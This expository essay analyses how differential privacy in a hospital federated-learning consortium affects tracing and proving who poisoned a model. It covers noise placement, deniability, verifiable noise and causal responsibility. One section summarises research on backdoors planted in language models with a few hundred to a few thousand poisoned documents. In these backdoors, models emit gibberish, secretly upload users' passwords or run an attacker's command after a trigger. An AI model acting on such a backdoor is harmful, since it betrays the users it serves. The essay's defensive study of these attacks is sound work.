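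Tracing may still fail when the privacy guarantee sets no useful limit on it. Kulynych and colleagues analyze state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6 and a tiny δ. Under the standard conversion, the release could raise an attacker's chance of inferring a personal attribute by more than 99 percentage points. Their own analysis limits the increase to 52 points in the worst case, and to less than 0.001 points for an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects one person in 10,000. They also cite experiments in which training with ε above 10 still prevented practical attempts to reconstruct training records. An investigator could likewise learn little from a model trained with record-level privacy, even though the guarantee permits tracing.

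### How few poisoned records are enough

The number of records needed for a backdoor matters because of group privacy. Souly, Rando and colleagues measured this number for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

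The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and again success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

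Two follow-ups in 2026 tested more harmful behaviour and needed more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that operates software tools so that it would secretly upload the user's passwords once the system date reached 2026. Over 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000. The share of poisoned examples in the training data again made no consistent difference. Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance, and four runs on the same mixture ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

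In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the first stage of training and kept the later stages clean. They wanted to produce an assistant that would run an attacker's program on the user's computer. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the malicious command on 20% of prompts containing a rare trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, 200 times fewer, it did so on 1.4%. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run and counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked.

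In these experiments, 250 poisoned records were enough to make a model produce gibberish, but an attacker with a more complicated aim may need several times as many. None of the experiments used medical images or differential privacy, which would probably raise the number. Still, they suggest that a consortium can't count on its size to dilute the poison, and they give a rough idea of how strict record-level privacy would have to be. To keep ε at 1 for the whole group of poisoned records, a consortium would need a per-record ε of 0.004 against 250 records and 0.0004 against 2,500. These values are far below the ε of up to 10 that Kulynych and colleagues describe as common in deep learning.

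### Records that belong to several hospitals

The consortium can limit how many records each hospital contributes, as a compromise between protecting individual records and protecting whole hospitals. If each hospital supplies at most 100 records and ε = 0.01 per record, group privacy gives a contributor-level ε of 1. But the 20 hospitals can then train on only 2,000 of their 100,000 records.

A hospital's records are harder to count when they have several owners. One hospital might take a scan and another might add the diagnosis, so either could have tampered with the record. If the consortium counts the record only under the first hospital, the second can influence more records than its limit allows, and the contributor-level guarantee no longer covers everything the second hospital did.

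*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) studies how to protect privacy when a training example contains private information about several people, as an email can about its sender and recipients. The paper links each email to all of these people. Its definition of privacy keeps the links fixed but allows the contents of every email linked to one person to change at once. Before training, a program selects emails so that nobody is linked to more than k of them.

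Their small example has five emails among four people and a limit of k = 2 emails per person. The program can keep one from Alice to Bob, one from Carol to Bob and one from Dave to Carol. It then drops the other two because both involve Bob, who has already reached his limit. A consortium could do the same with hospitals and scans, and then apply group privacy with the chosen k.

Finding the largest possible selection is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. Ganesh and colleagues used a greedy algorithm, which adds records one at a time as long as nobody exceeds the limit, and found that more elaborate versions rarely did much better. The program must choose records without using their contents, or the choice could leak information. The method also favours records with few owners. In medicine, this could exclude many patients treated at several hospitals, whose cases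 may be the most complicated.

### When accurate releases make tracing possible

Differential privacy makes tracing hard by making the output less accurate. Conversely, research on published statistics shows that releasing enough numbers with sufficient accuracy makes tracing possible.

In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that averages of genetic data from a study of people with a disease could reveal whether a particular person had taken part. The result surprised geneticists, and funders including the US National Institutes of Health restricted access to such averages. *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, later showed that a similar attack works even if the averages are distorted.

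Suppose that a study publishes the averages of d yes-or-no attributes over n people, with each attribute coded as +1 or −1. Let q be the list of published averages, y the data of the person being traced, and z the data of one random person from the same population who was not in the study. The attacker computes

score = y · q − z · q

The attacker concludes that the person took part if the score exceeds √(8d · ln(1/a)), where a is the tolerated rate of false positives.

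If the person did not take part, y and z are both outsiders' data and should match the averages equally well, so the score varies around zero. If the person did take part, their own data make up 1/n of every average. This raises the score by up to d/n, while chance moves it by on the order of √d, so the increase stands out once d is well above n². For 20 participants and a = 1%, the expected score reaches the threshold at about 15,000 exact averages if each attribute is evenly split in the population. With 100,000 participants, reaching the threshold would take hundreds of billions of averages.

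The limit on false positives holds however the study produced its averages, provided that the attributes are statistically independent and y and z come from the same population. How many participants the attack can trace depends more on what the study releases. If the averages are only roughly right, Dwork and colleagues prove that the attack will identify at least one participant with high probability, but not that it will identify any particular one. If the published numbers depend only on the average of the participants' data, the attack can trace every participant.

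Defeating this attack takes nearly as much noise as differential privacy requires. Few releases of statistics of this kind can therefore be accurate, detailed and untraceable without also being differentially private.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can trace a particular neural network trained without differential privacy, because a network's parameters are not averages of independent attributes. The attack also needs the suspect's data, and it tests whether the data were used, not whether they did any harm. If doctored X-rays turned up on a computer at hospital 7, a similar membership test on an unprotected model might still help an investigator find out whether the model had trained on them or somebody had put them there afterwards. Strong differential privacy would make the test's answer unreliable.

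### Evidence that the guarantee does not cover

The testing limit applies to conclusions drawn from the protected output. In *Analysis and Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*, Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe (2024) define that output as the trained model, which anyone may query or analyse freely. They note that side effects such as computation time and memory use can still leak information, as can programming errors. The guarantee does not limit what an investigator may infer from server logs showing that hospital 7's computers took twice as long as usual in the rounds when the backdoor appeared. It also does not cover hospital 7's own files, an employee's testimony or any updates that the aggregator saved before adding noise.

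The protection can also weaken when contributors' data are related. If hospital 7 gave its doctored X-rays to hospital 12, which used them in good faith, the honest and poisoned scenarios differ in two hospitals' contributions. With contributor-level privacy and ε = 1, the upper limit on the chance of detecting hospital 7 rises from 2.7% to 7.4%.

Some conclusions about a hospital do not depend on its contribution. Kifer and colleagues illustrate this with a study that linked smoking to cancer. Anyone can infer from its results that a smoker born after the study ended has a higher risk of cancer, but this does not breach that person's privacy, because the study never used their data. Similarly, suppose the white square comes from a brand of scanner that 12 of the hospitals use, and the model has learned to associate the square with healthy patients. Anyone who knows that hospital 7 uses this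 brand can conclude that its images probably carry the square. The model would support that conclusion even if hospital 7 had never joined the consortium.

Investigators can also combine the model with outside evidence. Suppose the logs alone make it 50% likely that hospital 7 is the culprit, and the other 19 hospitals share the remaining 50%. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the model can raise the odds that hospital 7 is guilty by a factor of at most e², or 7.4. The probability of its guilt could then reach 88%, compared with 28% when all 20 hospitals were equally suspect. The model could also lower that probability, but not below 12%.

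## Where noise is added and what the training record still shows

Two consortia can release equally private models but hold very different records of training, depending on who added the noise. The aggregator can add it, each hospital can add its own, or each hospital can add a small share of the required total. In all three designs, each hospital first clips its update to length C. Suppose the consortium needs noise with a standard deviation of σC in every entry of the sum of the 20 updates.

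### Noise from the aggregator

In the central design, the hospitals send clipped updates without noise. The aggregator sums the updates, adds noise once to the total and applies the result to the model.

The aggregator has therefore received 2,000 exact updates. If it saved them, an investigator can calculate responsibility scores almost as if the consortium had not used differential privacy. The difference is that the noise now causes part of the fall in the incident's loss, and that part cannot be attributed to any hospital.

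If the aggregator kept only the 100 noisy sums, they help the investigator little more than the released model does. The privacy calculation normally treats all 100 sums as public, so the limit on detection applies to them too. But programs usually generate random numbers from a short starting value called a seed, so an aggregator that kept the seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it to recover the exact sums.

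### Noise from each hospital

In the local design, each hospital adds the full noise, with standard deviation σC in every entry, before it sends anything. The aggregator's files then hold 2,000 noisy updates, each labelled with its sender. Local privacy covers everything a participant sends, as Talwar, Jina and colleagues explain in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2024). The consortium can therefore keep these files for years and give them to any investigator without weakening the privacy guarantee.

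This makes the model worse, because the sum now contains 20 independent lots of noise, with a combined standard deviation of √20 · σC, or about 4.5σC. In *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy*, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) explain that the error in counting grows with the square root of the number of participants under local privacy but stays constant under central privacy. They mention a Google system that used local privacy and failed to detect a signal common to a million users, despite billions of reports.

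Local noise can protect individual records instead of a whole hospital. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol called LDPSGD, in which each participant applies record-level privacy to its own training. This noise can be much smaller relative to the hospital's update, which makes tracing easier.

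### Noise in small shares

In the distributed design, each hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of only σC/√20, or about 0.22σC, and then masks its message for secure aggregation. The variances of independent noise add up, so the noise in the sum has the required standard deviation of σC.

Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, worked out how participants can add the noise themselves using the whole numbers that masking requires. Each participant clips its update, rounds the entries at random to nearby whole numbers and adds noise from a whole-number version of the Gaussian distribution. With 16 bits per entry, this was nearly as accurate as adding the noise centrally. The approach is still in use. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) also has each participant add a share of the Gaussian noise, and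 Google's Gboard keyboard learns to predict the next word from masked, noisy messages, according to Capano and colleagues.

Kairouz and colleagues note that their requirement is weaker than local privacy because only the sum has to be private. One hospital's small share of noise would give its update little protection if somebody removed the mask.

Each hospital also knows its own noise and can subtract it from the sum. If t of n hospitals might collude to do this, the variance of each share has to rise from σ²C²/n to σ²C²/(n − t). The consortium has to double the variance to allow for 10 colluding hospitals out of 20. If it allows for 19, each hospital has to add noise with the full standard deviation σC, as in the local design. In experiments by Capano and colleagues, protecting against collusion by all but one participant lowered accuracy by up to 70 percentage points.

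Several servers can avoid this problem by drawing the noise jointly, so that none of them knows it. No single server then holds a seed that an investigator could use to remove the noise. But generating one noise value this way took almost 1,000 times as long as drawing it locally, and it made federated training nearly 10 times slower overall.

For the hospitals, the basic designs compare as follows:

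| Design | Noise in each message | Noise in the sum | What the stored messages show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | None | σC | 2,000 exact clipped updates, if the aggregator kept them |
| Local | σC | 4.5σC | 2,000 noisy updates |
| Distributed | 0.22σC | σC | 100 noisy sums, and 2,000 masked messages that look random |

### How much evidence survives the noise

Suppose the hospitals used local noise and hospital 7 is the culprit. For each round, the investigator computes the gradient of the incident's loss at the saved model. Let u be the unit vector opposite to this gradient, so that moving the model along u strengthens the backdoor. Hospital 7's clipped update has a component ρC along u. If ρ = 1, the whole update served the backdoor, while if ρ = 0.2, most of it did something else, such as learning to recognise tumours.

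The investigator computes the dot product of u with the stored message:

u · message = ρC + noise

The noise here is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σC. Over T rounds, the signal adds up to TρC, while the independent noise grows only to √T · σC. Their ratio is

z = TρC / (√T · σC) = ρ√T / σ

With ρ = 0.2, T = 100 and σ = 1, z is 2. If the investigator divides every hospital's total by √T · σC, an honest hospital with no component along u scores around 0, the culprit scores around 2, and chance moves each score by about 1. An investigator who accepts a 1% chance of falsely accusing each honest hospital would detect the culprit 37% of the time. The culprit, Hospital 7, would have a 56% chance of getting the highest of the 20 scores, so the ranking is a useful lead but far from proof.

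Saving fewer rounds reduces detection much more with noise than without it. Saving every tenth round, the FLForensics default, would give a z of only 0.63 and a detection rate of 4.5%.

If each hospital had instead added only a share of the noise, each message would contain √20 times less noise. If somebody could unmask the messages, the same calculation would give z = 8.9, and noise alone would almost never make an honest hospital look like the culprit. Shares large enough to allow for 10 colluding hospitals would reduce z to 6.3.

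These figures depend on σ = 1, which is far too little noise for a meaningful contributor-level guarantee over 100 rounds. With σ = 20, the borderline value for this consortium, z falls to 0.1 for local noise and 0.45 for opened shares. Stored noisy messages are therefore mainly useful when the consortium protects individual patients well but whole hospitals only weakly.

The formula also ignores differences among honest updates. An innocent screening centre might have a component of 0.1C along u in every round, which would give it a score of around 1 under local noise and 4.5 with opened shares. The second score that FLForensics uses to clear such hospitals is noisy too. If the gradients for the incident and the unrelated input are perpendicular and the culprit's updates push only towards the incident, the difference between the scores has √2 times the noise, and z drops from 2 to 1.4.

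### Model size and similarity

Investigators and automatic filters often compare updates by cosine similarity, which local noise makes misleading. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Noise with standard deviation σC in each of d entries has a total length of about σC√d. With a million parameters and σ = 1, every message is about 1,000C long, although the update inside it is at most C long. The average cosine similarity between hospital 7's message and u is then about

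ρ / (σ√d) = 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.0002

For a model with a billion parameters, the cosine similarity is about 0.000006. Such a small value can still be evidence, because the cosine similarity of pure noise also shrinks as the model grows. Its standard deviation is about 1/√d for a model with d parameters, or 0.001 for a million parameters. The signal is 0.2 standard deviations in each round whatever the size of the model, which gives the same z of 2 over 100 rounds. The investigator should therefore judge a similarity by how much it would vary by chance, not by a fixed threshold.

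Model size does matter when comparing two noisy messages. The dot product of two updates is at most C², but with a million parameters the dot product of their noise has a standard deviation of about 1,000C². Filters that run during training often have to rely on such comparisons, because before an incident the defender doesn't know which direction to examine. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that noise added as the privacy protocol requires also hides poisoned updates from existing filters.

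The noise also makes an update's length useless as evidence. An update of length C adds about 0.0005C to the length of a 1,000C message, while random variation in the noise changes that length by about 0.7C.

### Deniability

Under local noise, an honest hospital could have sent any of the stored messages by chance. The same uncertainty that protects patients also protects a hospital suspected of poisoning the model.

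Suppose hospital 7 scores exactly 2. A culprit with z = 2 is 7.4 times as likely to get this score as an honest hospital with no component along u. But there are 19 honest hospitals, and there is a 35% chance that at least one of them scores 2 or more, so hospital 7's score may well be due to noise.

A dishonest hospital can also choose its "noise" instead of drawing it at random, then blame any odd result on randomness. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) points out that the same excuse makes cheating hard to identify in servers that are supposed to draw noise. Local noise also makes clipping hard to enforce, because when every honest message is about 1,000C long, the aggregator cannot tell whether the update inside is longer than C.

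### Poisoning under local privacy

Research on this problem began with surveys that count how many people have each of several items, such as a particular browser homepage. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) showed that stronger privacy makes such counts easier to distort. To correct for the noise, the server scales up every report, including false ones. In RAPPOR, a protocol Google has used, one report can add about 2.5 to an item's count when ε = 1, and about 20 when ε = 0.1.

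In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*, Sun, Imola and He (2026) simulated a million participants, 10% of them malicious, with 4,095 categories. At ε = 1, malicious participants who could send any report they liked raised the error to between 121 and 126 times normal under two protocols. When they had to draw their noise honestly and could only withhold reports they disliked, the error was 1.2 to 1.3 times normal, so most of the damage came from their freedom to make up reports.

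Wang and colleagues ran experiments that are closer to a hospital consortium's situation because they involve training neural networks. They attacked three protocols for federated learning with local privacy, using three datasets. The attacks significantly degraded the shared model, even when the aggregator used averaging rules that discard or limit unusual updates. The attacks aimed to reduce overall accuracy, so the results do not show how well a backdoor would survive.

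Some checks also work on reports that a server has already stored. For RAPPOR, Sun and colleagues compare every pair of reports and remove any that resemble another more than chance would explain. They prove that with n participants, the probability of removing any honest report is at most 2/n², provided the malicious participants chose their reports without seeing the honest ones. With 10,000 participants, that is 2 in 100 million. Few tracing methods offer such a strong guarantee against false accusations. But the check catches malicious participants only if their reports resemble one another, so a single malicious hospital would almost certainly pass.

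How well detection works also depends on the protocol. Cao and colleagues could detect almost all fake participants in one protocol, but their attack still worked against the same kind of detection in another.

### Proving that the noise was random

Verifiable randomness takes away a participant's freedom to choose its noise. The protocol of Sun and colleagues has three steps:

1. The participant sends a commitment to its data and to some random numbers of its own. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it fixes the contents without revealing them.
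2. The server replies with random numbers that it has just drawn.
3. The participant combines both sets of random numbers to compute its noisy report. It sends the report with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the participant followed the procedure and reveals nothing else about its data.

The participant must commit to its random numbers before it sees the server's. Otherwise, it could try many random numbers and submit the report it liked best, with a valid proof. Once it has committed, only one report will pass. The server cannot work out the noise, because it doesn't know the participant's numbers.

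A participant can still look at its report and decide not to send it. An earlier system, Verity, prevents this by having participants compute their reports in encrypted form, so they never see the contents. For a single yes-or-no answer, this took more than 20 minutes of computing for each participant and about as long on the server. Sun and colleagues accept that some participants may withhold reports, which cuts the time to under half a second and the messages to about a kilobyte. A consortium of 20 hospitals could record who failed to send an update, and repeated absences would look suspicious.

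This overhead is for a report that names one category, whereas a model update with a million parameters needs a million noise values. For servers that draw noise, Sun and He's method produces proofs between 50 and 4,000,000 times faster than an earlier system, with the largest gains at small ε. It uses a relative of the Laplace distribution. They consider the discrete Gaussian, which Kairouz and colleagues used, an open problem because the usual way to draw from it repeats a step an unpredictable number of times, and the proof needs a fixed number.

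Proving that a whole training run was private takes longer still. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that took 3 hours on a laptop to verify the training of a simple classifier on a standard set of handwritten digits. The previous method took about 100 hours. The new method relies on convexity, a mathematical property that deep neural networks lack, so it would not work for a typical X-ray model.

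Bell and colleagues also show that some such proof is necessary, because an auditor cannot confirm that a training program is private by running it on different datasets and examining the models. They prove that a dishonest developer can build a program that passes every test of this kind but reveals the training data to anyone with a secret key.

A statistical test of the noise takes fewer resources than a proof but gives weaker assurance, because numbers can have the right distribution without being random. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), one server draws the noise, a second adds more noise to hide the values, and a third tests whether the total has the expected distribution.

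Like other checks on procedure, these methods do not detect poisoned data, so the hospital with 250 doctored X-rays could still pass. Verifiable randomness makes it much harder to pass off chosen noise as bad luck, but real bad luck remains possible. A commitment could help an innocent hospital after an incident. The hospital could open it to show the investigator its exact update and prove that the update had not been changed since training. This would give up the update's privacy, so an honest hospital might refuse in order to protect its patients, and a refusal would not prove guilt.

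### Keeping the updates from before the noise

The central design provides both an accurate model and the best evidence for tracing, as long as the aggregator keeps the exact updates. But the ε that the consortium publishes does not limit what someone with those updates can learn. An employee with access to the server, or a court that ordered the consortium to hand over the files, could examine updates without noise, even though patients who read that the model has ε = 1 might reasonably assume that this limit applies to everyone.

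A consortium that keeps such a record should therefore say who holds it and for how long, and state that the published guarantee does not apply to the holder. The consortium could reduce the risk by splitting the record among several servers so that none can read it alone.

It could also train with central noise but store only a separately noised copy of each update, deleting the originals after each round. The model would be as accurate as before, and with σ = 1 in the stored copies, an investigator would have the same z of 2 as under local noise. The aggregator would still see the exact updates during training, but anyone who obtained the record later would not. The stored copies would need their own privacy guarantee, and the privacy losses from the record and the model would add up for anyone who had both.

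## What bounded influence proves about responsibility

The inequality that prevents a reliable accusation against hospital 7 also limits how much hospital 7 can affect the model. With contributor-level privacy, its poisoned data can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. A consortium could therefore argue that it needs tracing less, because no single member can do much harm.

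The blog post *Differential privacy and data poisoning* makes an early version of this argument and raises the main objection to it, that the attacker chooses how many participants to control. In its example, a Netflix dataset has ratings from about 500,000 users, but an average film has only 5,000 ratings. If 1% of users were malicious, they could submit as many ratings for that film as it has genuine ones. The post's response is that accounts often cost something to create. This response works better for a hospital consortium with contributor-level privacy, because hospitals are far harder to create than accounts. Under record-level privacy, one hospital can still falsify any number of its 5,000 records.

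### How much k poisoned records can achieve

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) formalized the argument as a theorem in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. Their attacker knows all the training data and the training algorithm, including the noise distribution, but not the noise actually drawn. The attacker can change, add or remove up to k records.

A cost C, which is never negative, measures how far a trained model is from what the attacker wants. In the hospital example, C could be the share of tumours marked with a white square that the model still detects. The attacker tries to lower J, the average of C over the randomness of training. For any quantity that is never negative, the average can be written as

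J(D) = ∫₀^∞ Pr[C(M(D)) > a] da

For each level a, the models with a cost above a form a set of outputs, so differential privacy applies to them. If D̃ differs from D in one record and δ = 0, then

Pr[C(M(D)) > a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[C(M(D̃)) > a]

Integrating both sides gives J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D̃). Group privacy extends this to k records:

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D)

To divide the cost by τ, the attacker must therefore change at least ln(τ)/ε records. Suppose models trained on honest data detect 90% of marked tumours on average. Cutting this to 9% (τ = 10) takes at least 231 doctored records if ε = 0.01 for each record, but might take only three if ε = 1.

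Ma and colleagues prove a matching limit for anything the attacker wants to increase, which can grow by at most a factor of e^(kε). If honest training misses 10% of marked tumours, a single hospital under contributor-level privacy with ε = 1 can raise the average miss rate to at most 27%. The limit on the detection rate alone would have allowed 67%. A consortium should calculate both limits, because the limit on the detection rate is sometimes stricter. For 250 records at ε = 0.01, it is the stricter of the two and allows an average miss rate of up to 93%.

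A positive δ weakens the protection. The theorem guarantees that the attacker can never reduce the cost to zero when δ = 0, but not when δ is positive and k is large enough. In the example with ε = 0.01, a δ of 0.00001 removes the limit at 681 records, about 14% of one hospital's data.

Ma and colleagues also attacked small private models. One, trained with ε = 0.1 on data from 310 orthopaedic patients, predicted whether a patient's vertebrae were abnormal. By altering up to 100 records, they pushed it towards classifying a small cluster of abnormal patients as normal. Another, trained with ε = 1 on 1,598 records, predicted wine quality scores. By altering 100 of those records, they moved its prediction for one of the worst wines towards a high score.

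With k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows the cost to fall by a factor of 22,000, much more than the attacks achieved. Ma and colleagues could not tell whether the theoretical limit was too loose or the attacks were too weak. The experiments used simple linear models, so they are a poor guide to how an X-ray network would behave.

### Certified predictions

Later research applied the same idea to individual predictions. Suppose the consortium trained many models with the same private procedure and let them vote on an X-ray, and 95% voted "tumour". With δ = 0, k malicious hospitals could raise the 5% of wrong votes to at most 5% × e^(kε). For ε = 1, two hospitals could raise it to at most 37%, so the correct answer would keep its majority, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this against three.

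*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie et al., 2022) found that stronger privacy gave a stricter limit on the attacker's cost but did not necessarily certify predictions against more attackers. For example, if the extra noise needed for ε = 0.5 left only 70% of the models voting correctly, the vote would be safe against one malicious hospital instead of two.

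A backdoor is harder to certify against because the attacker changes the test image as well as the training data. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena and colleagues (2026) handle this by adding noise to the test image too. They certify image classifiers trained with DP-SGD against an attacker who adds or removes a limited number of training records and makes a small change to the test image. They also report that a certificate published in 2023 did not account for how the effect grows as more records are changed.

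The method requires training many models, and its robustness can reduce accuracy. In a consortium, every extra model trained on the patients' data would also use up more of the privacy budget.

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) add noise to the training records themselves and train on random subsets. Their certificates can cover attacks limited in both the number of records changed and the size of each change. This suits a trigger such as a small white square, which alters few pixels, although the attacker's false labels need a separate limit.

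These certificates apply to a vote among many models. A consortium that releases one model has only a single random draw from the training process, and an investigation starts because that draw turned out badly.

### Differential privacy as a statement about causes

Responsibility depends on what hospital 7's data caused. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, show that differential privacy with δ = 0 is equivalent to a limit on causal effects. Let do(Dᵢ = d) mean setting the data that hospital i submits to d while leaving everyone else's data alone. For any two versions d and d′, and any output o,

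Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d′)]

The ratio of these two probabilities is what medical researchers call the relative risk, so differential privacy limits the relative risk to e^ε.

A survey's result can be closely associated with a person's record even when the record itself has little effect on it. In an example from Tschantz and colleagues, Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's record also reveals something about Byron's, but changing only the record she submits leaves his as it was. Differential privacy limits the effect of such a change whether or not people's data are independent, although some researchers had concluded that it works only if they are. The limit on the effect of hospital 7's submission therefore holds even if another hospital in the same city sends very similar X-rays.

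The limit also covers the model's consequences, such as a missed tumour months later, as long as hospital 7 affects them only through the data it submitted. A backdoor may add another route, because somebody has to put the white square on the patient's X-ray. If the culprit does this after the model's release, differential privacy does not limit the effect.

### The excess share

Let p₁ be the probability of the incident given the data that hospital 7 actually submitted, and p₀ the probability if it had submitted honest data. The excess share is the fraction of the risk that its poisoned data added:

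excess share = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − p₀/p₁

With δ = 0, p₁ is at most e^ε · p₀, so the excess share is at most 1 − e^(−ε). For k colluding hospitals it is at most 1 − e^(−kε):

| Contributor-level ε | One hospital | Two colluding | Five colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.69 (ln 2) | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

An ε of ln 2 corresponds to a relative risk of 2. Courts have often used a relative risk above 2 as a criterion for legal responsibility, according to *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013). If the consortium trained with ε = ln 2 or less, a lawyer for hospital 7 might argue that the hospital's data were probably not the cause, since they account for at most half of the risk.

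That argument has a problem if δ is positive. Honest training rarely produces a reliable backdoor, so p₀ may be tiny. If p₀ is one in a million, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, then p₁ can be nearly 13 in a million and the excess share can be 92%. The incident would still have been very unlikely in advance, but the investigator is examining one that has already happened.

### Why the excess share is not a defence

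Even with δ = 0, the lawyer's argument is wrong. The relevant question is whether this incident would have happened if hospital 7 had submitted honest data. Tian and Pearl call the probability that it would not have happened the "probability of necessity."

If the training noise has 100 equally likely draws, and the incident occurs in 10 of them with honest data and in 20 with poisoned data, the excess share is 50%. If the poison only adds incidents, 10 of the 20 would have happened anyway, so the probability that the poison was necessary is also 50%. But the poison could instead prevent the incident in the 10 draws where honest data would have led to it, and cause it in 20 others. The excess share would still be 50%, but the poison would have been necessary for every incident that occurred.

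The relative risk is 2 in both cases, so a privacy guarantee cannot tell them apart. For a poison that increases the risk, Tian and Pearl prove that

1 − p₀/p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

as long as there is no confounding, which here means that hospital 7's choice of data is unrelated to the other causes of the incident, including the noise. The upper limit is 100% unless p₀ and p₁ add up to more than 1, so for a rare incident it rules out nothing. The excess share equals the probability of necessity only if, in addition, the poison never prevents an incident. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls confusing the two a common fallacy.

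In an artificial example, a training program flips a fair coin, and the model fails on heads if hospital 7 submits dataset A and on tails if it submits dataset B. The model fails half the time with either dataset, so ε = 0 and the excess share is zero. Yet whenever the model fails, the other dataset would have prevented the failure with the same coin flip.

The assumption that poisoning never prevents a mistake is more plausible for a backdoor that works reliably than for a single misdiagnosis. Doctored X-rays that teach a model to ignore marked tumours will rarely stop it from missing one. But changing 250 records also changes the later steps of training, which may remove an ordinary mistake that honest data would have produced.

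Differential privacy sets an upper limit on the excess share, but the excess share is only a lower limit on the probability of necessity, so the two together set no upper limit on hospital 7's responsibility. At ε = ln 2, however, an accuser can never use the relative risk alone to prove that the poison was more likely than not the cause. Other evidence may still prove it. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, likewise says that the probability of causation may exceed 50% even when the relative risk is below 2.

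The example with 100 draws assumes that the noise would have been the same if hospital 7 had been honest. This assumption makes sense for a program that computes its noise from a seed. An investigator who had the seed and all the hospitals' data could rerun the training with an honest dataset in place of hospital 7's, though somebody would have to decide what that dataset should contain.

In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) consider processes that remain random even when all their causes are fixed. In such a process, if hospital 7's data were replaced, the noise would be drawn again. If there are no hidden causes, the probability of necessity is 1 − p₀, or 90% in the example.

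An innocent hospital would score almost as high. If it had submitted slightly different honest data, a fresh draw of the noise would have led to the incident 20% of the time, so its probability of necessity is about 80%. For very rare incidents, every participant's probability of necessity is close to 100%. Watson and Beckers also prove that the limits that need no extra assumptions are the same whether or not the process is truly random, so treating the noise as truly random does not fix the lawyer's argument.

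### When a backdoor appears anyway

Suppose the consortium announced a contributor-level ε of 1, with δ = 0.00001, and the released model has a reliable backdoor that honest training would produce with a probability of 0.1%. A lone culprit could have raised this probability to at most 0.27%. The culprit may have been lucky, or the backdoor may have arisen by chance without one. But the investigator should also consider explanations that make the backdoor more likely.

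Several hospitals may have contributed to it. If seven did, the limit on the probability disappears, because e⁷ is about 1,100. They could all have used the same contaminated source of images without conspiring.

The bound on each update may also have gone unenforced. If the hospitals clip their own updates, a culprit can skip this step, and the calculation behind ε no longer applies to that hospital.

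The implementation may also be faulty. For example, the program may add too little noise. Tschantz and colleagues cite studies that used statistical tests to find violations of differential privacy. An investigator could run the training program many times on two test datasets that differ only in one hospital's data, then check whether any outcome is more than e^ε times as frequent with one dataset as with the other, after allowing for δ and sampling error. A clear violation would show that the guarantee is false, but passing the test would not prove it true.

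A small doubt about the implementation can quickly become the leading explanation. Suppose a lone hospital did poison its data, and that before the incident there was a 1% chance that the implementation was faulty. Suppose also that with a faulty implementation the poison would work half the time. Once the backdoor has appeared, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a faulty implementation at 65% or more:

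(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0027) ≈ 0.65

The investigator should therefore check the code and the clipping before accusing several hospitals of conspiracy.

### How many participants it takes to steer a model

Solanki (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action under Differential Privacy*, studied groups of people who coordinate changes to their data to steer a company's model. For example, gig workers might do this to influence the system that assigns their jobs. The group adds a signal, such as a hidden watermark in an image, to its records and gives those records a chosen label. It succeeds if the trained model gives that label to other inputs with the signal. This works the same way as a backdoor, whatever the group's motives.

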